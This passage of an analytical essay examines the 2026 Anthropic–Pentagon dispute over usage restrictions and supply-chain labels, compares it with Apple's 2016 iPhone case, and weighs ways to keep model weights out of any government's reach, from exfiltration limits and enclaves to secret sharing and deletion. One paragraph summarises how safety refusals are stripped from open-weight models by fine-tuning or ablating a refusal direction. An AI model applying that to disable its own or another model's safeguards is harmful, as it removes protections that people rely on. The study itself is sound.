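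Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The government argued that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly, but Lin found no evidence for this.

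The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had also described the label more narrowly than Hegseth's post did. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

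The D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber." He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

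Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage," which suggests that it means deliberate deception. She did not think Congress meant the act to cover a contractor that was "honest and upfront" about its restrictions, and she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

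The two rulings are compatible because the statutes define the risk differently, and the majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But Henderson's reading of the 2018 act seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could cover almost any developer. The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage less convincing. Hegseth had been willing to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, but a signature would not stop a company that planned to tamper with its next model.

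Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not ruled by November 20, and the case had not settled. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. While the case is open, the 2018 label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

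### How the dispute compares with 2016

| | Apple, 2016 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | New software to weaken the lock on one phone | Permission for every lawful use of an existing model |
| Legal basis | A court order under the All Writs Act | Procurement laws, plus a threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Whom refusing might harm | Victims of crimes that the phone's data could help solve or prevent | Troops who depended on Claude |
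| Whom agreeing might harm | Other iPhone owners, if the software spread or the FBI asked again | Americans under surveillance, and people killed by an unreliable weapon |
| The government's alternative | A vendor that could hack the phone | Rival AI developers |
| Pressure outside court | Public argument over terrorism and privacy | A government-wide ban and a threat to Anthropic's customers |

Apple's signing key gave it control over what ran on Farook's phone, but Anthropic had no such control over the installed copy of its model. Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from ignoring the restrictions. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's consent partly because it would depend on the company for later versions. Anthropic also could not claim it was being forced to do engineering work, which was one of Apple's main objections.

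In 2016, the government had to go to a judge first, and Apple did not have to write any code while it contested the order. In 2026, Trump and Hegseth acted first, and Anthropic had to wait 27 days for a court to suspend their orders. Anthropic's legal position was also weaker in one respect, because courts generally let the government choose its suppliers, so a developer that refuses a contract term can expect to lose the contract. Anthropic's strongest claims were about what the government did beyond ending the contract.

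Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether it could have overridden the restrictions. Lin thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The threats are partly compatible, because a military can depend on a supplier it does not trust. But it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for combat.

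The disputes also differed in when the government had an alternative. The FBI had a working alternative to Apple's help only after it went to court, while Hegseth said from the start that he could buy from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Competition made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic, and it limited what the refusal could achieve, because another company could supply a model for the same uses. It also weakened the case for the label, since the Pentagon could have protected itself by switching suppliers.

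Apple and the government mostly argued in public, and the government did not threaten Apple's other business, but Anthropic faced a commercial threat within days. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that without the injunction it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its Pentagon-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller developer might have given in before a judge ruled.

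Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military service secretaries and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while a fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed one for the Pentagon. The government also wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyberdefense. In April, while government lawyers were defending the label, White House officials discussed working with Amodei on the model. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

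## Holding weights so that no one person can hand them over

Apple could put the contents of locked iPhones out of its own reach because it had no use for them. An AI developer needs its model's weights to answer each customer's prompt, so it cannot give up access to them and stay in business. To make itself unable to hand over the weights, the developer would need a system that keeps the model running but lets nobody at the company copy them, even if ordered to. Developers have already built parts of such a system to prevent theft.

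### How well developers protect weights now

In a 2024 report for the US research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
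| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) of a report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading developers at about level 3, which may be generous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its most capable models from most attackers, but it excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Before May 2025, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

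Anthropic considers anyone a sophisticated insider if they have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A company would need these same employees to carry out a government order, so Anthropic's current protections do little to stop them from handing over the weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, and restricting outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI does not specify which attackers it expects to stop. In August 2026 it tightened these controls for Astra, a model it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

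Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, it calls for roughly level 4 security and controls that prevent even a chief executive from getting around the developer's rules on using its models. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it thinks a careful developer that stopped to do so might fall behind careless ones. In a November 2026 securities filing, it said it had met the threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models.

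Level 5 is further away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people, including AI developers, chip suppliers and national security leaders, who are drafting a standard for it. Level 5 buildings and hardware take years to plan, and Anthropic (2026) said in February that some of the strongest safeguards would be hard or impossible for one company to achieve without governments. *After Mythos*, from the US policy institute IAPS, urges the National Security Agency to help developers and data centers detect threats to their weights. A developer that wants the best protection from foreign governments will probably need its own government's help, which makes it harder to keep weights from that government.

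### Second approvals and limits on outgoing data

Since May 2025, Anthropic has required a second employee to approve any request for access to weights and has limited how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. A second approval stops a bribed engineer, a thief with one stolen password, or an official who quietly persuades one employee to help.

Requiring two employees to approve any transfer of the weights does not stop a lawful demand addressed to the company, because managers can tell both employees to approve it. If the demand is a US court injunction, it also binds officers and employees who know about it, so a judge could hold an approver in contempt for refusing. An approver could resign, but the company could appoint a replacement.

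Because model weights are large, a low limit on outgoing data makes stealing them over a network slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have sent more than 10 gigabytes of stolen material out over its network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it.

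| Connection speed | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

These times are upper limits, because an attacker could make the weights much smaller before sending them, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

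A popular service must also send replies to its customers. If 100 million people each received a thousand words a day, at about six bytes a word, the replies would amount to 600 gigabytes a day. In less than two days, the service would send out more data than the model contains. Despite this, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to tighten the limit. Text compresses better than weights, so a developer can compress legitimate replies. It can also put its most capable model behind a weaker one, which sends the stronger model short questions and writes the full reply itself.

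A developer that limits how fast data can leave its network can also lift the limit, and a court could order it to. An employee could bypass the network altogether by copying a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive. The limit would matter more if the developer could not change it quickly, for instance because it was built into the data center's hardware, and if guards kept portable drives out. A transfer lasting weeks would give a judge time to suspend an unlawful order before the government had a complete copy.

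### Weights that only approved hardware can open

Encrypting weights in storage and in transit leaves them readable while the model runs. Secure enclave computing, which some services use to hide conversations from their operators, can close this gap as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps only the encrypted file.
2. A server starts an enclave and uses remote attestation to prove which program is inside.
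3. A key service checks the program against an approved list. If the program is on the list, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and answers prompts, but its program has no function for writing the weights out.

An administrator who copied the weights file would get only encrypted data. But someone has to maintain the list of programs approved to decrypt it, and that person has the same kind of power Apple had with its signing key. A government could order the developer to approve a program that copies the weights to a disk. Writing the program would take little work, so the developer would have little basis for objecting to the labor involved. It would have to argue instead about the order's legal basis, the harm of exposing its most valuable secret, and whether officials need a copy at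 all.

A developer could give up this power by fixing the list permanently. It could not then repair a security flaw or move the model to new chips, and it would lose the model when the old hardware wore out. Few companies would accept that for a product they have to maintain.

The arrangement also fails if a readable copy exists anywhere else. Training produces weights outside the system that serves customers, and researchers need to experiment on them. A May 2025 talk, *Security*, mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although developers were increasingly keeping them inside data centers. Anthropic sells its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Officials could also order any cloud company that runs a model on its own machines to help.

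Physical attacks in 2025 showed that enclave hardware has its own weaknesses. IAPS recommends more research on enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware, and a small trial to learn whether advanced protection is practical and what it costs. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had prototyped running its main work on systems cut off from other networks, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The company had mostly measured lost productivity and had not built matching physical security.

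### Splitting the key among several people

The developer could also stop any one person from controlling the decryption key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. For example, the key could be split among five people so that any three of them can recover it.

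Suppose the secret is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The person setting up the system chooses two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The secret is the curve's value at x = 0. Each holder gets the value at one other point:

| Holder | Calculation | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
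| 1 | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 18 = 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 32 = 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 50 = 72 | 6 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out its value at zero. Using a standard formula, holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results, which gives 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = −26. Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

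Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 know that the curve passes through 1 and 10, but exactly one curve fits both values for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so they have no reason to prefer any of the eleven. If the secret were 0, for example, the curve would be 8x + 4x², which also gives 1 and 10.

A real system works the same way but uses a 256-bit key and a much larger prime than 11. The developer splits the key rather than the terabyte of weights, so each holder keeps a short number that fits on a card.

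Once three holders combine their shares, however, the complete key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Servers running the model also hold the key or the decrypted weights in memory. Splitting the key therefore protects stored copies well but does little for running copies, unless the shares are combined only inside an enclave. In the strongest version, the holders would also control the list of approved programs. Adding a program that copies the weights would then require three of the five holders to agree, but so would every software update, including an urgent repair.

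### When every key-holder lives in one country

Splitting the key among five Americans does not put it beyond the reach of a US court. A grand jury could subpoena three of them, or the government could get a single order telling the company to collect the shares. An employee who holds a share for the company could not refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that a person who keeps a company's records cannot use that right to withhold them.

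The US government once proposed its own version of split keys. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, was an encryption chip for telephones and other communications equipment. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) explain in *From Clipper Chips to Claude* that the National Security Agency developed its encryption method and that federal agencies would have been able to read the protected communications. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one at a Commerce Department agency and the other at the Treasury, and investigators with legal authority would have obtained both.

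The split guarded against a single dishonest official, as Anthropic's second approval guards against a single dishonest employee. But the split gave no protection from the executive branch as a whole, because both agencies belonged to it. The administration wanted to give the public strong encryption without losing the ability to carry out lawful wiretaps. Opponents answered that anyone who broke into the system could use the same access.

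In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw of a different kind. Each call carried a block of data that told investigators which key to look up, and the receiving phone checked this block using a code with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, then talk with strong encryption that investigators could not open. By 1996 the plan had effectively ended.

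If outsiders held keys to the weights to keep the government out, that would reverse the Clipper arrangement. But the objection to Clipper would still apply. The few people able to unlock the weights would become targets for spies and criminals, whichever side they were meant to protect.

### Key-holders in several countries

Placing the holders in different countries is the only one of these arrangements that could put weights beyond a single government's legal reach. How well it does so depends on the number of shares needed. A government that can compel enough holders to reach that number gets the key. One that can stop enough holders from taking part prevents everyone else from using it. With five holders, the numbers are:

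| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Holders a government must compel to get it | Holders a government must stop to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Raising the number of shares required makes a forced handover harder and a shutdown easier. If any three of five shares are enough and each holder lives in a different country, no government acting alone can force either. If two of the holders are the developer's employees in California, the US government is one share short. If it also held a share, as a condition of some agreement, it would have the three it needs.

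American officials could ask an allied government to order the holder in its country to cooperate. The treaties for such requests mostly cover criminal evidence, and requests under them take months, so they would be of little use for a Defense Production Act order. The United States could still press its allies privately, and an ally that depends on American defense might agree quickly.

A court would also ask whether the developer really lacks control. US courts already require companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. If the holders approved every routine restart when the developer asked, a judge could order the developer to ask in the usual way. The arrangement works only if the holders can learn why the developer is asking and are free to refuse, which means the developer no longer decides whether its own model runs.

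A court could also hold the purpose of the arrangement against the developer. Splitting a key among several people has a security purpose, as iOS 8 did, because it protects against theft. Moving some of those people abroad adds little to that protection, so a court might conclude that the developer did it to avoid American orders. That would weaken the inability defense, as the offshore trust did in *In re Lawrence*.

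US export controls are another obstacle, because if they cover the weights, they also restrict giving foreigners the keys. The developer could argue that one share reveals nothing, but three foreign holders together could rebuild the key. The Commerce Department could also forbid foreigners from taking part, with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. If too few American holders remained, the model would stop the next time the servers needed the key.

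The government's strongest objection is that a panel of private citizens in several countries could decide whether the US military kept using an American model, and their own governments could pressure them to withdraw it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the supply chain label in September 2026, ruling that a supplier's motive does not matter. A developer with foreign key-holders would find it harder than Anthropic did to argue that it could not shut off a model during a war.

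### An outside trustee

A developer could instead give some of the shares to a trustee, such as a law firm or a nonprofit. The trustee might have written instructions to approve ordinary software updates, but to release a copy of the weights only after a court had heard both sides. The trustee would have its own lawyers and would be bound by the terms of the trust, not by the developer's managers.

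An American trustee would have to obey a lawful order, whatever instructions it had been given. Some offshore trusts have a clause that removes a person's powers as soon as a court tries to force them to act. In *FTC v. Affordable Media*, the foreign trustee used such a clause to remove a couple as co-trustees after a court ordered them to bring their money back to the United States. The Ninth Circuit still found that the couple controlled the money.

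A trustee would be much more useful against informal pressure. A chief executive facing the kind of commercial threat that Anthropic faced in 2026 might quietly agree to supply the weights to save the company. If a trustee with no government contracts had to approve the release, officials would need a formal order, which a judge could examine and the developer and trustee could contest separately.

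The trustee would also have to review each new program the servers needed, perhaps in the middle of the night during an attack. The protection would be worthless if the trustee approved everything without understanding it, but taking a week to decide would harm the service. It would need its own engineers, paid in a way that did not make the trustee depend on the developer.

### Ordering the developer to run the model

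A developer with sealed weights can still answer prompts, so a government can order it to process the government's requests, for example through the priority power in the Defense Production Act. For many purposes, such as searching software for flaws, this would be as good as having a copy of the weights, because the agency needs only the model's answers.

If the developer kept the weights, officials still could not retrain the model to remove its refusals. But if the same enclaves hid the government's prompts from the developer, usage restrictions would be as hard to enforce as they were on the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

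A developer could make itself unable to run the model alone only by giving outsiders the power to stop it. But if three outside holders had to approve each use, they would need to read millions of prompts a day. If they approved only restarts, they would have to choose between service for everyone, including the government, and service for nobody.

### Deleting the weights

Deleting every copy of the weights is the only method certain to prevent a developer from handing one over. If the weights are encrypted, the developer only has to destroy the key. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key and no other copy of it exists, destroying three shares is enough, because the remaining two reveal nothing. The iPhone's erase setting also worked by destroying a key.

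Deleting a model would end the developer's own use of it and its customers' access. It also would not remove copies held by others. Anthropic installed Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where it could not switch the model off, let alone erase it. Some of what the government wants would also survive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model, unlike its weights, is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's expertise. A developer that deleted a model could usually train another at great expense, and officials could then try to order it to do so.

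A developer may delete an old model's weights on a regular schedule, unless a contract, a preservation duty or a court order forbids it. But under 18 U.S.C. 1519, a person who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter can go to prison for up to 20 years. This applies even if the investigation is only expected. The prosecution must prove intent, and a message saying that the weights should disappear before the subpoena arrives would be strong evidence of it.

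Automating the deletion would not solve the problem, because a system that erased the weights when a warrant arrived would be evidence of the intent that the statute punishes. A company could design storage that erased itself when someone broke into the cabinet, and defend it as protection against burglars. The iPhone's erase setting similarly worked the same way against a thief as against an FBI agent.

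### What developers have proposed

Neither Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap nor OpenAI's governance framework proposes a way to keep weights from the developer's own government. Developers may still have considered one, since Anthropic removes some details from its published roadmap and other developers may have unannounced plans. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their protections as defenses against theft and misuse, and both work with the US government on testing their models.

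Anthropic's recommended controls on chief executives come closest to preventing one person from handing over the weights. Anthropic wants developers to limit what their most powerful employees can do with a highly capable model, including changing it without permission. Such controls could stop a chief executive from secretly giving officials a copy of the model or a version without safeguards. The developer could still lift the controls by a formal decision, and a court order would bind it.

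Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could in principle hold some of the keys. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic briefs the trust on its risk reports, and the trust can ask for an outside review of them. The policy's governance section does not give the trust control over access to weights.

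## Where the comparison with the iPhone fails

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, several commentators likened it to Apple. Lee and colleagues fully accepted the comparison. They traced a line of disputes from the Clipper chip through the iPhone to Claude, and argued that the same engineering claim runs through all of them, that altering a product's safety design for one powerful user creates weaknesses for all the others. They also discuss Google, where thousands of employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google declined to renew the contract, and Lee and colleagues think the Pentagon concluded that it could not rely on companies' goodwill.

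Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, wrote that Anthropic's dispute "echoes" Apple's, and predicted that the Pentagon would get its way through the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon never used the act. Swant and Kantrowitz (2026), in *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future*, compared the two companies' reputations. Apple's refusal helped build its reputation for privacy, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store the weekend after Anthropic refused. But they thought Anthropic's position was much less straightforward, because the government punished it in ways it had never punished Apple.

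The comparison works for a company that openly refuses to weaken its own safeguards. The claim that weakening security for one customer endangers the rest is sound for iPhones, which all accept software signed with Apple's key, and for a chat service whose customers share the same sealed servers. It is weaker for models, because if Anthropic trained a version of Claude that never refused and installed it only on the Pentagon's machines, the public version would be as safe as before. Everyone else would be at risk only if the altered version leaked or the government misused it.

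Keeping weights out of a government's reach goes further than refusing to change a product, and the comparison breaks down there in five places.

### Apple locked itself out as well

iOS 8 prevented both Apple and the police from reading a locked phone. A developer that withholds its model weights from the government can still run the model, sell its answers and use it to help build the next one. Courts excuse a company that truly cannot comply with an order, but this developer could comply because it still has the weights.

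Apple gave up less of its ability to get into locked iPhones than people remember, though. In its February 2016 motion, *Apple iPhone Access MOTION to COMPEL*, the government pointed out that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply," because it still had the signing key. In San Bernardino, Apple too was refusing to use a power that only it had. That is a good reply, but it means that withholding weights resembles guarding the signing key, which Apple defended by disputing the court's authority and the burden of the work, rather than iOS 8, which ended Apple's ability to extract data from locked phones.

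A developer can also argue that it treats everyone alike, since no one can buy a closed model's weights and the government can buy its answers like any other customer. But in 2016 the government complained that Apple wanted "technology, rather than the law" to control access to data. That complaint is stronger against an AI developer, because its managers decide who may use the model and for what.

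### One phone or a general capability

The passcode to Farook's phone would have given the FBI access to one man's messages, contacts and movements. Weights reveal little about any one person, but whoever has them can use them to write software, search for security flaws or sift millions of records, running as many copies as their computers allow. Apple's signing key falls between the two, because it could help open many iPhones.

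| | Farook's passcode | Apple's signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it in ordinary business | The phone's user | Apple, to approve software | The developer, to answer every prompt |
| What a copy allows | Reading one phone | Making software that any iPhone will accept | Running the model for any purpose, and retraining it |
| What else the holder needs | The phone | The phone, and time to guess its passcode | Computers and some engineers |
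| Can the owner make a stolen copy useless? | Yes, by changing the passcode | Not on existing phones, whose chips permanently trust it | No |

Copied weights also come without most of a model's safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can investigate suspicious requests, filter answers, limit how much each customer uses and close accounts. A copy of the weights includes only the model's trained refusals, which the holder can remove.

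One way to remove a model's refusals is to retrain it briefly on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, as researchers did cheaply with Llama 2 in 2023. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, describes a method that needs no further training. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference between the two. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce that difference, it mostly stopped refusing, and its other abilities barely changed. The method worked on 13 chat models with published weights. It requires access to the weights, so a customer who only sends prompts cannot use it.

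A general capability is also hard to confine with a court order. Judge Pym's order covered one phone, and a file made for that phone would not have run on another. A judge could let agents copy a set of weights for one purpose only, but would have no easy way to find out if they used the weights for another.

Apple also argued from generality in 2016, when eWeek quoted its chief executive, Tim Cook, as saying that the FBI's technique could be used "over and over again, on any number of devices." If that was a reason to refuse, the wider range of uses for a general-purpose model is a stronger one. But armed forces already hold many dangerous capabilities under rules that legislatures set, and a model is useful to them because it is general. Even Lee and colleagues noted that the stakes differ, because a weakened phone reveals what someone said, while a compromised AI system decides what should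 happen.

### No one can take a copy back

If the FBI had read the messages on Farook's iPhone, the intrusion could not have been reversed, but it would have affected only Farook, who was dead, and the people he wrote to. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, so a court that later found the transfer unlawful could not be sure that officials had deleted every copy.

Cook's warning about reuse applies to model weights too, since the software the FBI wanted was also a file. But the California order let Apple keep that file on its own premises, and Apple could have deleted it after agents got into the phone. The government offered no such arrangement in 2026 because it never asked for its own copy of a model.

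Weights become less valuable to a government that wants the best model available as newer models overtake them. This is less reassuring about theft, because an outdated tool still works on people with outdated defenses. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and demanded payment, used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

### The user's privacy and the developer's control

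iOS 8 protected the people who owned the phones. Secret weights protect the developer's trade secret, its revenue and its say over what customers do with the model. The Fourth Amendment protects people's own papers and belongings, so a developer cannot easily invoke its users' privacy to defend a file that holds none of their conversations. It has to rely on its property rights, on free speech and on the limits of the government's powers.

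Apple's motives were also mixed, since privacy helped it sell phones. A developer that withholds weights may be protecting people who have never used its product. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance concerned Americans whose movements and browsing records the government can buy without a warrant, and those records can reveal as much as a search of their phones. Ben Thompson, who disagrees with Anthropic on almost everything else in the dispute, wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that many supposed safeguards against surveillance were just the effort it took, which AI removes.

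This reply is persuasive for surveillance, but the protection lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions on the military before the talks failed. A new chief executive at an AI developer could drop a restriction by signing a contract, whereas Apple would have had to change its software before it could read a locked iPhone, whoever was in charge.

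### Published weights leave nothing to demand

A government can download a model with published weights, retrain it and run it on classified machines without telling anyone. Apple could publish every line of the iPhone's operating system and each phone's contents would stay locked, because the secret that protects them is separate from the phone's design. A model has no separate secret of this kind, since the weights that must be kept secret are also the product.

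Publishing weights is a kind of inability by design, since the developer can no longer withhold the model from anyone, including the government. The government then has no reason to compel a handover, but it could still try to block the next release, or demand users' conversations if the developer also runs the model as a service.

Some people prefer this outcome. Thompson argues that closed models give their owners "unimaginable power," that others will build powerful models anyway, and that AI will be the best defense against AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people working on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance to have the same published models as everyone else and "exactly nothing on top of that." Buterin's rule would deny governments a special advantage, but it would also give criminals and hostile states the same models, and developers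 could not cut off their access.

### What governments and companies have lost

Giving a government a copy of the weights means trusting it to keep the copy safe. Two of the most secretive US agencies lost control of some of their most dangerous software within about a year of each other, and companies' security record is no better.

| What leaked or was at risk | When intruders or insiders took it | When the public learned | Known damage |
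|---|---|---|---|
| NSA hacking tools | Unknown | August 2016 to April 2017 | WannaCry and other attacks |
| CIA hacking tools ("Vault 7") | April 20, 2016 | March 7, 2017 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and danger to CIA staff |
| US telecom companies' call and wiretap data | Unknown | 2024 | Stolen call records, private communications and data on court-ordered surveillance |
| Weights of Meta's first LLaMA model | Early 2023 | March 2023 | Anyone could download the model |
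| OpenAI's internal discussions | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Stolen details of its technology |

The NSA found a flaw in Windows, built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and did not tell Microsoft for several years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other tools, and began publishing the collection in August 2016. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, the group published EternalBlue a month later, and WannaCry began spreading on May 12.

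According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices, and 46 others had problems such as shutting down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Patients in five areas had to travel farther for emergency care. The disruption would have been worse if a researcher had not found a way to stop the attack that evening.

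Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. The comparison fairly describes the government's failure to secure what it held, but it leaves out the victims' own security failures. Every infected NHS organization was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, and better firewalls would have protected them even so. Inspectors had checked security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

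The CIA's leak came from one of its own programmers, Joshua Schulte. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, Schulte had given himself back access to a project after losing it in a staff dispute. Managers noticed, took away the programmers' administrator rights and warned him, but he had secretly left an administrator session open. One evening, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his access, copy the unit's entire archive of hacking tools from the backups and delete the logs. He sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them almost 11 months later.

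The CIA could not tell afterward how much data the Vault 7 thief had taken. Its estimate ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes (Roll Call, 2020). A model with a trillion weights needs one terabyte, which falls within that range. The agency's own task force had a more worrying finding, quoted in Schneier (2020), *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*: if a foreign state had stolen the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss." In a letter about the task force's report, Senator Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, blamed a culture that put creativity and collaboration, which AI developers also value, ahead of security.

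The telecom intrusion exposed a system that phone companies run on the government's behalf, because they must be able to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In 2024, investigators discovered that hackers linked to China had entered several companies' networks. The hackers had reached the systems that let agencies track people's communications, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China denied involvement.

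This is the best evidence for Apple's 2016 warning that access built for police will also attract spies, but the two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Officials later said they thought the hackers were after Americans' information more generally (Fortune, 2024), and in December 2024 they still did not know how many victims there were.

AI companies have a shorter security record than Apple. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI data centers.

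Two leaks involved model weights. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Both leaks apparently started with people outside the company who had received a copy. A government agency that obtained the weights would also hold a copy outside the company, though with much stronger security.

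These cases show why a second copy adds risk, even in careful hands. Suppose thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and a 1 percent chance of stealing the government's. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one is 5.95 percent. If the government's copy is as exposed as the developer's, the chance is 9.75 percent. However good the government's security is, a second copy can only add to the risk, unless the developer gives up its own. The government would reduce the risk more by helping to guard the existing copy. The cases do not show that governments are worse custodians than companies, because the public hears about failures and not about secrets that stayed safe. It would not have heard about Vault 7 if Schulte had sold the files quietly.

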